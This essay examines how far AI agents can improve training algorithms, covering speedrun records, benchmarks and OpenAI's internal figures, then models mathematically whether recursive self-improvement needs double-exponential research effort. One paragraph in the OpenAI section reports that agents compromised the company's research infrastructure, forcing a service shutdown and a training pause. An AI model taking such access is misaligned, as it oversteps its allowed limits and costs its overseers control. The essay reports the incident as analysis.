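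Outsiders rarely learn which ideas get this far. One exception is Muon, an optimiser that came out of the GPT-2 speedrun and was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People invented Muon, but its history shows that an idea from a contest with training runs lasting minutes can end up being used to train large models.

### Faster code in the speedrun and at Google

The speedrun is useful for comparing agents with people because its records are public. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Each record had to beat the last one, so the baseline was always the fastest code submitted so far.

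Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

- Hiverge improved the way the work is divided among the chips and changed how some of the network's connections operate.
- Locus merged several calculations into one kernel.
- Aster made a kernel use memory more efficiently.
- Station changed the schedule for the size of the adjustments and had the model start with shorter stretches of text.

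The gains from Locus and Aster came entirely from faster code. Station improved the learning procedure, and Hiverge did some of both. Station also found that the contest code had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

None of the four came up with anything like Muon. This is weak evidence about agents in particular, since most human records in the same period were also modest, and four cases are too few for a comparison. The compute used in the agents' searches, the number of failed attempts and the amount of human guidance are all unknown. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that its agent needs over 20 times fewer attempts than earlier systems, which would make it practical to search with training runs that last hours. If this is right, it matters more than the record, because the time and compute needed for each trial are among the main obstacles to work on training algorithms.

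The clearest case of AI improving a leading model's training run also concerns code. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That saving is worth a lot of money, but the learning procedure did not change. The two figures also imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that.

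### Asking agents to rewrite the algorithm

Chi and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether agents can improve the way a model learns. They collected ten research programs. Eight of them train a model, each with a different kind of algorithm, including fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning, and making the model forget specific material. The other two combine or trim finished models without further training.

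An agent gets four hours on one high-end chip to improve the program, and only the code is kept. For the tasks that involve training, a fresh run of up to 12 hours then produces the model that is scored. The baseline is the original program under the same conditions. To average results across very different tasks, Chi and colleagues use a scale where 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original program's result, and 1 is a perfect score.

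They tested six AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, at various levels of reasoning effort. The average score across 290 attempts was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent made the program worse or produced nothing usable.

The scoring scale makes these results look worse than they are. A perfect score on one task would require a model to predict every word of ordinary text with certainty, which no training algorithm could achieve. No human experts attempted the tasks, so nobody knows what a good researcher would score in four hours.

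Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 kept the learning procedure the same and changed things like the length of the run, the numerical settings or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the data or the kind of feedback the model learns from. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group.

The original programs got no tuning beyond what their developers had done, so some of the improvement over 0.1 is probably just tuning. The average of 0.126 gives a rough idea of how much. On that reading, most of the larger gains came from changes to the learning procedure. Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems changed the learning procedure more often, so part of the gap between the averages reflects better systems. One task with unusually high scores also widens the gap. Without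 that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

In that task, the program trains a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the model solves 17% of them with the original method. Several agents raised this to 100%. They noticed that an ordinary program could work out the best move in every position, so they used one to generate large numbers of solved puzzles and trained the model to imitate the solutions. This was sensible and did change the learning procedure, but it isn't a better reinforcement-learning algorithm. It would be useless for problems that nobody knows how to solve, where reinforcement learning matters most.

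The gains were much smaller on tasks closer to the way companies train language models. When the agents tried to improve the fine-tuning of a coding model, the best of 29 configurations raised its score from 0.127 to 0.138, and almost all the others matched the original or did worse. When they tried to improve a method for using a larger model to teach mathematics to a small one, the best result was 0.449, up from 0.436. Researchers have already worked intensively on both kinds of training, so there may have been fewer improvements left to find.

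More reasoning effort raised scores, mainly because it made agents more likely to change the learning procedure. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Spending mattered less, as a typical configuration of the strongest GPT-5.6 version cost more than twice as much as one of Claude Opus 5 and scored lower.

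### Training a model from start to finish

PostTrainBench tests agents on a more practical task. Each agent gets a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and has ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a given test as much as possible. The agent can use any training method and gather its own data. Lim and colleagues studied records of 1,338 such attempts, covering seven tests and four base models.

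They describe the agents as reliable at carrying out training because, on average, the resulting models beat the base models on every test. This is a bit generous, since by their own count only 900 of the 1,338 attempts started a training run.

Lim and colleagues' main finding is that agents almost never change their strategy, meaning the combination of training method, data source and training stages. The strategy changed in 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1%. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code usually adjusted all the model's weights, while agents in OpenAI's Codex usually adjusted a small set of added weights. Both groups then spent the remaining hours on settings and data formats, even when the model was getting almost every question wrong.

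To find out why, Lim and colleagues ran controlled experiments with a base model of 1.7 billion weights, tested on school mathematics, programming and competition mathematics. They repeated each set-up three times, with ten hours on four chips. The base model averaged 5.4%, and the version its developer had trained for users averaged 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 33.3% working alone, and 48.6% with a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its progress. Claude adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 about changing strategy.

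The researchers then intervened in an attempt already under way, telling the agent to switch to a particular alternative. The alternative beat the agent's original approach on all three tests, by up to 17 percentage points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept to its plan every time.

The last result suggests that agents can use other strategies but lack the judgement to choose them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they rarely switch. Lim and colleagues made one attempt per test, and they chose both when the agents should switch and which strategy they should switch to. Because human experts supplied the judgement, the experiment shows how much that judgement was worth, but not how hard it would be to automate.

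PostTrainBench measures something different from Chi and colleagues' benchmark because it starts from a model without post-training, so an agent can gain a lot by applying well-known methods competently. It is more informative to compare the agent's model with the developer's own post-trained version, which presumably had far more data and computation behind it. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports results for four base models on competition mathematics, which has the hardest problems. The base models solved about one problem in sixty. The best set-up with an AI agent averaged one in thirty (3%), and the developers' versions averaged 29%.

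### What OpenAI reports about its own research

Public benchmarks give agents a few hours and one or a few chips. The leading companies have far more resources and internal tools, and OpenAI has begun publishing figures on how its researchers use them. Its September report covers the whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure. By mid-August 2026, agents there were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

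A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where the agents' performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Type of task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
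| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | – | 25% (August–October) |

A doubling in seven months is fast, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents themselves. This could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which tasks to avoid, which raises it.

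An agent may save a researcher time even on a task it can't finish alone. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one human intervention. Researchers evidently value this help. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, the median researcher said 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff. These are large numbers, although the question was hypothetical and people tend to overvalue a tool they have just reorganised their work around.

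Spending has risen even faster than success. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson reports this pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase reflects a shift to more expensive models. These figures measure what goes into the research, so they don't establish growth in useful research effort, let alone better training algorithms. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, partly because OpenAI had more computation.

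The September report also sorts the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Use of agents grew in all six between January and August. Writing code was the largest category at the start, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November OpenAI still regarded humans as central to AI development.

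The agents have caused delays as well. In July, OpenAI discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The computation used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. A company that relies on agents to improve its training has to keep checking what they do, and the success rates don't include the time this takes.

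### Which parts of training AI improves readily

The cases used different baselines, so their gains aren't comparable in size. They do show where the gains came from:

| Case | Baseline | Computation | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, first round | Karpathy's hand-tuned code | About 700 short runs in two days | Training time down 11% | Mainly settings |
| GPT-2 speedrun | Previous record | Eight chips per run; search cost unknown | Four of 77 records | Mostly faster code, some learning procedure |
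| AlphaEvolve | Existing kernel | Unknown | Gemini's training time down 1% | Faster code |
| Chi and colleagues' benchmark | Original algorithm | 4 hours to search, up to 12 to train | 0.1 to 0.166 on average | Learning procedure in under half of submissions |
| PostTrainBench, controlled runs | Base model | 10 hours on four chips | 5.4% to 33.3% with the agent alone | Known training methods |

AI systems readily improve settings and kernels, and they can apply known training methods without much help. In all this work, they get a clear score within minutes or hours. They sometimes change the objective or the update rule, which often helps, but they usually do so only when they reason at length. They are worst at noticing when a whole approach has stopped producing improvements.

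This mostly fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will help most where results are easy to check. The 25% success rate for serving code, which runs finished models, fits less well, because they named the efficiency of finished models as one of the areas where AI should do best. This may be because making a single kernel faster is a small, self-contained problem, while serving code has to work with a large system that the agent only partly understands. If so, easy checking is necessary but not sufficient for AI to do well.

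Research without a clear score is harder to study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on an experiment with two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down their main research questions, and agents with thousands of dollars' worth of computation tried to answer them. Two papers are a small sample, but using unpublished ones avoids a weakness of the speedrun and similar contests, where the agent may have read about the solution during training.

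All of these findings may soon be out of date. Lim and colleagues' experiments used a model that Anthropic had already replaced several times, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers might be able to train away agents' reluctance to change strategy by rewarding them for switching at the right time. Lim and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of runs for this purpose, in which one copy of an agent continues and another switches.

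The evidence so far is mixed on whether training algorithms are a bottleneck. Agents can clearly work on the problem, and OpenAI's figures suggest that they take over more of the work every few months. But their most dependable gains come from code and settings, where the possible gains are often limited. None of these agents has publicly produced an optimiser or objective that beats a well-tuned alternative and then spreads to leading models, the way Muon did. Such a result would be stronger evidence that the bottleneck is easing.

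## Calculating how fast optimisation power must grow

The double-exponential claim is about how much research effort the loop would need. The easiest way to calculate this is to assume a company could buy any amount of effort, and to leave aside how much of it AI systems would supply.

### The Jones law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into technological progress, and several recent models of self-improvement start from it. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for optimisation power, and otherwise in the form that Ord uses, it is:

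*dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)*

The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which efficiency rises. The other symbols are:

- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of research, or how much progress a unit of effort buys when A is 1.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well effort adds up when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.41 times the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
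- **β** (beta) describes the fishing-out effect, or how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which makes β easier to interpret:

*growth rate of A = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)*

Once A has doubled, the same effort produces half the growth rate if β is 1, and a quarter if β is 2. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find, so constant effort is enough for exponential progress.

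The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes an equivalent definition, in which output doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research inputs. If r is 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency takes two doublings of cumulative effort, a fourfold increase.

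The Jones law treats r as a constant. Ord calls raising A to a fixed power natural and convenient, but only one very specific way to model the feedback. Some versions of the double-exponential claim assume instead that r falls as A rises.

### Steady progress takes exponential effort

Suppose a company wants A to grow at a constant rate g. Setting the growth rate equal to g and solving for E gives:

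*E^λ = (g/δ) · A^β*

*E = constant × A^(β/λ) = constant × A^(1/r)*

Effort has to rise as a fixed power of efficiency. If A triples every year, which is roughly the recent pace, E must multiply by 3^(1/r) every year, which is exponential growth whatever the value of r. In five years A would rise 243-fold, and the effort required would be:

| Returns to research (r) | Growth in E each year | Growth in E over five years | Final size of a team that starts with 1,000 people |
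|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 times | 15.6 times | 15,600 |
| 1 | 3 times | 243 times | 243,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 59,049 times | 59 million |

No company could hire 59 million researchers, so if r is 0.5, AI systems would have to do nearly all the work. If r is 0.1, effort would have to multiply by 59,049 every year. That is still a single exponential, but no research programme could sustain it for even two years. To argue that self-improvement will stall, it is therefore enough to show that the required effort follows a steep enough single exponential, rather than a double one.

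If effort stays constant, progress continues but slows. When λ and β both equal 1, the same effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year, so an algorithm whose efficiency triples in the first year goes from 1 to 3, then to 5, 7, 9 and 11. After five years its efficiency has grown 11-fold, compared with 243-fold if it had tripled every year.

Doubling the growth rate g requires multiplying effort by 2^(1/λ) immediately, which is a factor of two if λ is 1 and four if λ is 0.5. After that, effort has to grow faster, because A is rising faster.

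### Accelerating progress does not always take a double exponential

An intelligence explosion would need the growth rate of A to rise, so steady exponential growth is arguably too modest a target. But progress can accelerate in different ways, and they require very different amounts of effort. The table compares three paths over five years:

| Doublings of A in each year | Total doublings | Total gain in A | Type of growth |
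|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 32 times | Exponential |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 32,768 times | Faster than exponential |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 | 2.1 billion times | Double-exponential |

If r is 1, effort has to rise by at least as much as A does. It has to rise more on the two accelerating paths, because progress on them is faster in the last year than in the first. With λ at 1, this multiplies the required rise by 5 on the middle path and by 16 on the last path.

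On the middle path, progress speeds up every year, but effort does not grow double-exponentially. Ord gives a similar example, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and reach about 1,300 times its starting value after a year. The exponent here grows as t², which is far slower than in a double exponential, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

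Under the Jones law, effort has to grow double-exponentially only if efficiency does. The demand for "ever larger gains" in the strongest version of the claim is therefore stronger than it sounds, because it requires the number of doublings per year to grow by a constant factor each year. Progress would already be accelerating if that number rose by a constant amount each year.

Cunningham and colleagues reported that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, which is about 1.35 doublings of efficiency a year. If that rate started at 1.35 and doubled every year, A would rise about four-trillion-fold in five years. Training algorithms would probably reach some limit on their efficiency before then, however much effort went into them.

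A target that sounds more ordinary can require optimisation power to grow double exponentially in any of three cases. The effort required may multiply with each additional unit of efficiency, capability may be measured by the logarithm of efficiency, or researchers may be assumed to search blindly.

### If every unit of efficiency costs more than the last

Under the Jones law, each *doubling* of A costs a constant multiple of the previous doubling. Suppose instead that each additional *unit* of A costs a constant multiple of the previous unit. The difference in wording is small, but the difference in cost is enormous. If the cost of the next unit doubles with each unit gained, exponential growth in A requires:

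| A | Cost of the next unit | Effort to double A from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 120 |
| 8 | 128 | 32,640 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion |

Raising A by one unit takes 2^(A−1) units of effort, so the effort required grows double-exponentially when A grows exponentially. If effort grew only exponentially, A would rise by about the same amount each year. With constant effort, A would rise even more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

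The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect something like this. He argues that fields with many different problems follow a "law of logarithmic returns", in which every doubling of total resources produces about the same benefit. Under his assumptions, the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery matters far more than the others.

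If a field has ten problems that take a day each, ten that take 10 days, ten that take 100 days and so on, the first ten take 10 days altogether, the next ten take 100 and the next ten take 1,000. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before it, for ten times the work. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern whether researchers choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost, start with the easiest, or work on everything in parallel. He expects the pattern to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

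Logarithmic returns lead to a double exponential only if the benefits add. Suppose that each solved problem improves a training algorithm. It could add a fixed 0.1 to A, or it could multiply A by 1.1:

| Total work in days | Problems solved | A if each adds 0.1 | A if each multiplies by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 110 | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 1,110 | 30 | 4 | 17.4 |
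| 11,110 | 40 | 5 | 45.3 |

If the gains multiply, every tenfold increase in work multiplies A by 2.6. This is the Jones law with r at about 0.41, so steady exponential progress requires effort to grow exponentially. Reaching an A of 100 takes about 100,000 days of work. If the gains add, reaching the same level means solving 990 problems, which takes a 100-digit number of days.

Improvements to training algorithms seem closer to multiplying A than to adding to it. People usually report them as percentages, which makes sense because an optimiser that needs 10% fewer training steps saves 10% of the computation whether a run would otherwise have needed 100 units or 25. If each improvement instead added a fixed amount to A, later ideas would have to save ever smaller percentages just because earlier ideas had worked.

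This happens to some extent, because gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and because neglected parts of an algorithm hold back the rest. Both effects lower r, and could do so repeatedly. But r would have to fall in a very particular pattern to produce the table of doubling costs.

If each unit of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, cumulative effort has to double A times for efficiency to double once. So r is 1 when A is 1, a half when A is 2, a quarter when A is 4 and a sixteenth when A is 16. Someone who believes this version of the claim should expect estimates of r to halve every time the efficiency of training algorithms doubles.

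The progress since GPT-2 limits how steeply the effort needed for each unit of A can have risen. Suppose A was 1 in 2019 and 700 in 2026. If the effort had doubled with every unit, the last unit would have taken 2^698 times as much as the first, which is impossible. A rise of 1% per unit is possible, and would mean the last unit took about 1,000 times as much effort as the first. But raising A from 700 to 1,400 would then multiply the effort per unit by about 1,000 again, as much as the previous nine and a half doublings did together. Past progress can't rule out such a steep rise, but it isn't evidence for one either.

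### If capability is the logarithm of efficiency

The same double exponential appears under the ordinary Jones law if capability means the logarithm of A and this logarithm has to grow exponentially. Let K be the number of times A has doubled since some starting date, so that A = 2^K. With r constant, the requirement is:

| Capability (K) | Efficiency (A) | Effort if r = 2 | Effort if r = 1 | Effort if r = 0.5 |
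|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |

The effort columns give A^(1/r) and leave out the extra effort needed to move faster. Each doubling of r delays the explosion in effort by one row but doesn't prevent it.

Mathematically, this is the same argument as the one about the cost of a unit. Writing the Jones law in terms of K instead of A makes that clear. The rate at which K rises is proportional to the growth rate of A, and A^(−β) is the same as 2^(−βK), so:

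*dK/dt = constant × E^λ × 2^(−βK)*

Each extra unit of K multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^(1/r). For r = 1, the effort doubles each time, as in the table of doubling costs, but with K in place of A. The two arguments differ only in which quantity has to grow exponentially. The first requires exponential growth in efficiency, A, and makes an unusual assumption about effort, while the second makes an ordinary assumption about effort but requires extreme progress, because K itself has to grow exponentially.

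One argument for measuring capability by the logarithm, K, rather than by A is that on many tests, AI systems improve by roughly similar amounts each time the computation behind them is multiplied by a constant factor. If people care about what a system can do, and this improves by one step with each doubling of A, then K could be the more sensible measure.

But K doesn't have to grow exponentially for self-improvement to accelerate. If an improvement that doubles A also halves the compute needed to run finished systems, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In that case the loop depends on A directly. Someone could still choose exponential growth in K as a goal.

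K also has no natural starting point. If a researcher counts from 2019, efficiency has doubled about nine and a half times, and "doubling K" means another nine and a half doublings. Counting from an earlier algorithm gives a larger K, so doubling it takes more progress. The number of doublings per year doesn't depend on where the count begins.

### Chess and the choice of unit

Progress in chess, Ord's example, can be measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP, puts the long-run improvement of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year.

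An alternative measure, which Princeton CITP calls ExpElo, is the exponential of the Elo rating. It makes identical predictions, but uses the ratio between two players' ratings instead of the difference. A gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to a ratio of ten, so a program that starts at 2,000 and gains 50 points a year goes:

| Years | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
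| ExpElo, relative to the start | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

One row is linear and the other exponential, although both describe the same programs playing the same games. Taking the logarithm of any measure that grows exponentially gives one that grows linearly, and exponentiating reverses this.

Princeton CITP argues that Elo is the natural choice for measuring chess skill. Officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides human players into classes at equal intervals of 200 points. In an earlier post in the same series, Princeton CITP observed that computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for over 30 years, but ratings had risen only linearly. It concluded that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligent machines would be only linearly better at designing their successors,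 and there would be no intelligence explosion.

This is a reasonable challenge to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the conclusion depends on applying the Elo scale to machine design, where nobody has established what the equivalent scale would be. The scale's convenience for ranking human players is weak evidence that it measures what matters for research. Gaining 400 points multiplies a chess program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, and someone who bets on chess might well find those odds a more natural measure of strength.

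Erdil and colleagues suggest a practical rule for deciding whether to use a series X, its logarithm or its exponential as A. Researchers should choose the version that eventually grows exponentially when research inputs grow exponentially, because the Jones law suits measures that behave this way. For chess, exponentially growing inputs have produced linear gains in Elo, so the right A is the exponential of Elo.

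The rule is helpful, but it means some of the law's success comes from the choice of units. If someone picks a measure because it makes the law fit, the fit isn't evidence that difficulty rises gently.

Algorithmic efficiency has an advantage here because it has a physical meaning. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it to measure progress in the chess program Stockfish. Researchers measured how many Elo points the program gains from extra computation, then converted each code improvement into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. If doubling the computation were worth 50 points, for example, a code change worth 50 points would count as one doubling of A. A steady rise in Elo then becomes exponential growth in efficiency.

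Efficiency also remains a meaningful measure when performance reaches a ceiling. In 2018, Princeton CITP cited research suggesting that perfect chess would be rated around 3,600, about 100 points above its estimate for the strongest program. If so, no amount of effort can make Elo ratings grow exponentially, or even linearly, for long. But a program that played perfectly could still become more efficient by finding the same moves with less computation.

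The choice of unit doesn't change how much effort a given course of progress takes. Improving an algorithm from A = 2 to A = 65,536 takes the same number of researchers and chips whether we record the gain as 15 doublings or as a factor of 32,768. The unit only affects which course of progress people call "exponential". A claim that exponential progress needs double-exponential effort therefore needs to specify the unit. Under the Jones law, the claim is false for exponential growth in A but true for exponential growth in log A, which steady algorithmic progress has never achieved.

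Ord adds that some conclusions still hold when the measure changes. For example, if A goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the measure. General measures of AI progress need the same caution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially or faster in recent years, but Ord points out that it could in theory become infinite without the systems matching human intelligence, because they would only need to be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

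### If the search is blind

In the remaining argument, searching for better training algorithms is like drawing tickets in a lottery, where each possible algorithm is a ticket. Almost all are useless, a few are good and a tiny number are excellent. A researcher who draws at random needs about 1,000 draws to find one in the top thousandth.

Bits are a convenient unit for the result of such a search. Finding a design that only one in 2^k designs can match takes *k* bits of optimisation, so a one-in-1,024 design takes ten. A blind search needs about 2^k trials to achieve *k* bits. If *k* has to grow exponentially, the number of trials grows double-exponentially:

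| Bits (k) | Trials needed | Time on one chip at five minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | 21 hours |
| 16 | 65,536 | 7.5 months |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 41,000 years |

A training run in Karpathy's autoresearch lasts five minutes. The term "optimisation power" can be confusing because some writers use it for the bits a search achieves and others for the effort that goes into it. In this table, the bits grow exponentially and the trials grow double-exponentially.

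#### How rare the best designs are

Even with blind search, a double exponential follows only if very good designs are extremely rare. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the mathematics. After K random draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. The size of any improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, which is how quickly designs become rarer as quality rises.

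Three kinds of tail give very different results. In the simplest thin tail, each additional *unit* of quality halves the share of designs that are good enough. In a heavier tail, known as a Pareto distribution, the share halves with each *doubling* of quality. In an even heavier one, a log-Pareto distribution, it halves each time quality is *squared*. The approximate numbers of draws needed are:

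| Quality of the best design | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Pareto tail | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Log-Pareto tail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For the same exponential progress, the number of draws must grow double-exponentially if the tail is thin, exponentially if it is Pareto, and only linearly if it is log-Pareto. Common bell-shaped distributions have thin tails, so the blind-search argument does not depend on an unusual distribution. If each draw takes one unit of effort, the Pareto case behaves like the Jones law with r = 1.

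Here too, the result depends on whether we measure efficiency, A, or its logarithm. If log A has the thin tail in the table, then A has the Pareto tail. Improvements to training algorithms come mostly as percentages, so a thin tail for log A is at least as natural an assumption as a thin tail for A. If log A does have a thin tail, even blind search can make A grow exponentially with effort that grows only exponentially.

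Jones thinks thin tails are realistic for the economy as a whole. If the tail were Pareto, new ideas would be large on average, and a constant number of valuable ones each year would be enough for steady growth. If it is thin, each idea is small, and the number of valuable ideas each year has to keep rising. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which supports the thin tail. This evidence is indirect, though, because patent counts also depend on the law and on companies' incentives to file.

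Jones argues that exponential growth can still continue. He describes ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients, each of which can be included or left out, make 2^N possible recipes. If researchers add ingredients at an exponentially growing rate and learn how good the resulting recipes are, the number of recipes they have considered grows double-exponentially. A thin-tailed distribution of recipe quality then yields exponential progress, even though the number of researchers has grown only exponentially.

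This works only if researchers can rule out nearly all combinations without a training run, which is doubtful for training algorithms. Twenty possible changes to an algorithm can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and testing each combination for five minutes would take one chip about ten years. With forty changes, it would take about ten million years.

#### What makes search better than blind

Keeping partial successes makes the biggest difference. A combination lock with 20 dials, each with 35 positions, has about 8 × 10³⁰ possible combinations. A thief who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct position, the thief needs at most 700 tries. The number of tries then grows linearly with the number of dials, and so with the number of bits, instead of exponentially.

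Autoresearch gets feedback on partial progress, so it can keep each success and build on it. In Karpathy's two-day session, the agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments this way, or one in 35. If it had instead made 700 independent random draws from a fixed distribution, it would be expected to set a new record only about seven times. The comparison is rough, since some of the 20 changes may have only appeared to help by chance, but it suggests that the session was far from a blind search.

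*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* includes both kinds of search. Its AI can improve through a brute-force search of the space of possible optimisation algorithms or through hill climbing, in which it makes small changes and keeps the ones that help.

Researchers can improve on blind search in several other ways:

- *Records of earlier trials* help to predict which settings are worth trying. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, the best classical tuning program clearly beat random search by using such records.
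- *Theory and published work* rule out most possibilities before any test. An agent that copies an idea from the GPT-2 speedrun starts from the results of other people's searches.
- *Cheap early tests* let researchers drop most bad ideas before spending much on them, if small runs are a good enough guide to large ones.
- *Gradients* indicate which way to adjust every weight at once. They make the training of a single model extremely efficient, but are rarely available for the training algorithm itself.

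The lack of gradients is the best argument for taking the blind-search premise seriously. Search without gradients can do better than chance, but it doesn't always. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, one AI agent did worse than random guessing.

If two changes help only when made together, testing either one alone gives no signal, and finding a pair of one-in-35 changes takes about 1,225 trials. Useful changes can also become half as common after each success, so that each success takes twice as many trials as the last. Even then, the effort required grows as a single exponential, not a double exponential, if each success improves efficiency by a fixed percentage and the target is a fixed number of successes a year.

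### The premises that the claim needs

Rising difficulty alone therefore doesn't show that optimisation power must grow double-exponentially. If progress in A is exponential, that requirement follows only if r keeps falling as A rises, roughly in inverse proportion to it. Additive gains would make r fall this way, as would blind search through designs whose efficiency distribution has a thin tail. If r is constant, the claim instead requires the premise that the number of doublings of A per year must grow exponentially.

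The premise about the number of doublings is the hardest to defend, because progress can accelerate even if it is false. The premise about r is more plausible and can be tested. Past measurements of r help test it mainly if they cover a long enough period to show a trend, because a single estimate, however precise, can't show whether r is constant or falling.

If r falls, the effort required might also grow faster than a double exponential. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best performance that any neural network could achieve with a given amount of computation. Suppose that training algorithms could never become more than 1,000 times as efficient as they are now. Threefold annual gains could then continue for only a little over six years, whatever the level of effort. As A approached the ceiling, r would fall towards zero, and the effort needed for each further gain would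 rise without limit. Over a short period, it could be hard to tell whether a falling r was following the steady pattern of a double exponential or approaching such a ceiling.

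## Comparing the power needed with the power the loop supplies

To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, effort has to rise as A^(1/r). A company that relies on people has to hire enough researchers to follow that curve. If AI systems do the research, effort rises automatically as training algorithms improve, but it may not rise fast enough.

### Closing the loop

Ord writes the effort that automated research supplies as:

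*E = C × A*

C is the computation the company devotes to research by AI. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. The equation has no term for human researchers, so it describes a company that has automated research completely. It also assumes that a more efficient training algorithm reduces the computation needed to run the finished systems, or raises their productivity, by the same factor.

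Substituting this into the Jones law gives:

*dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

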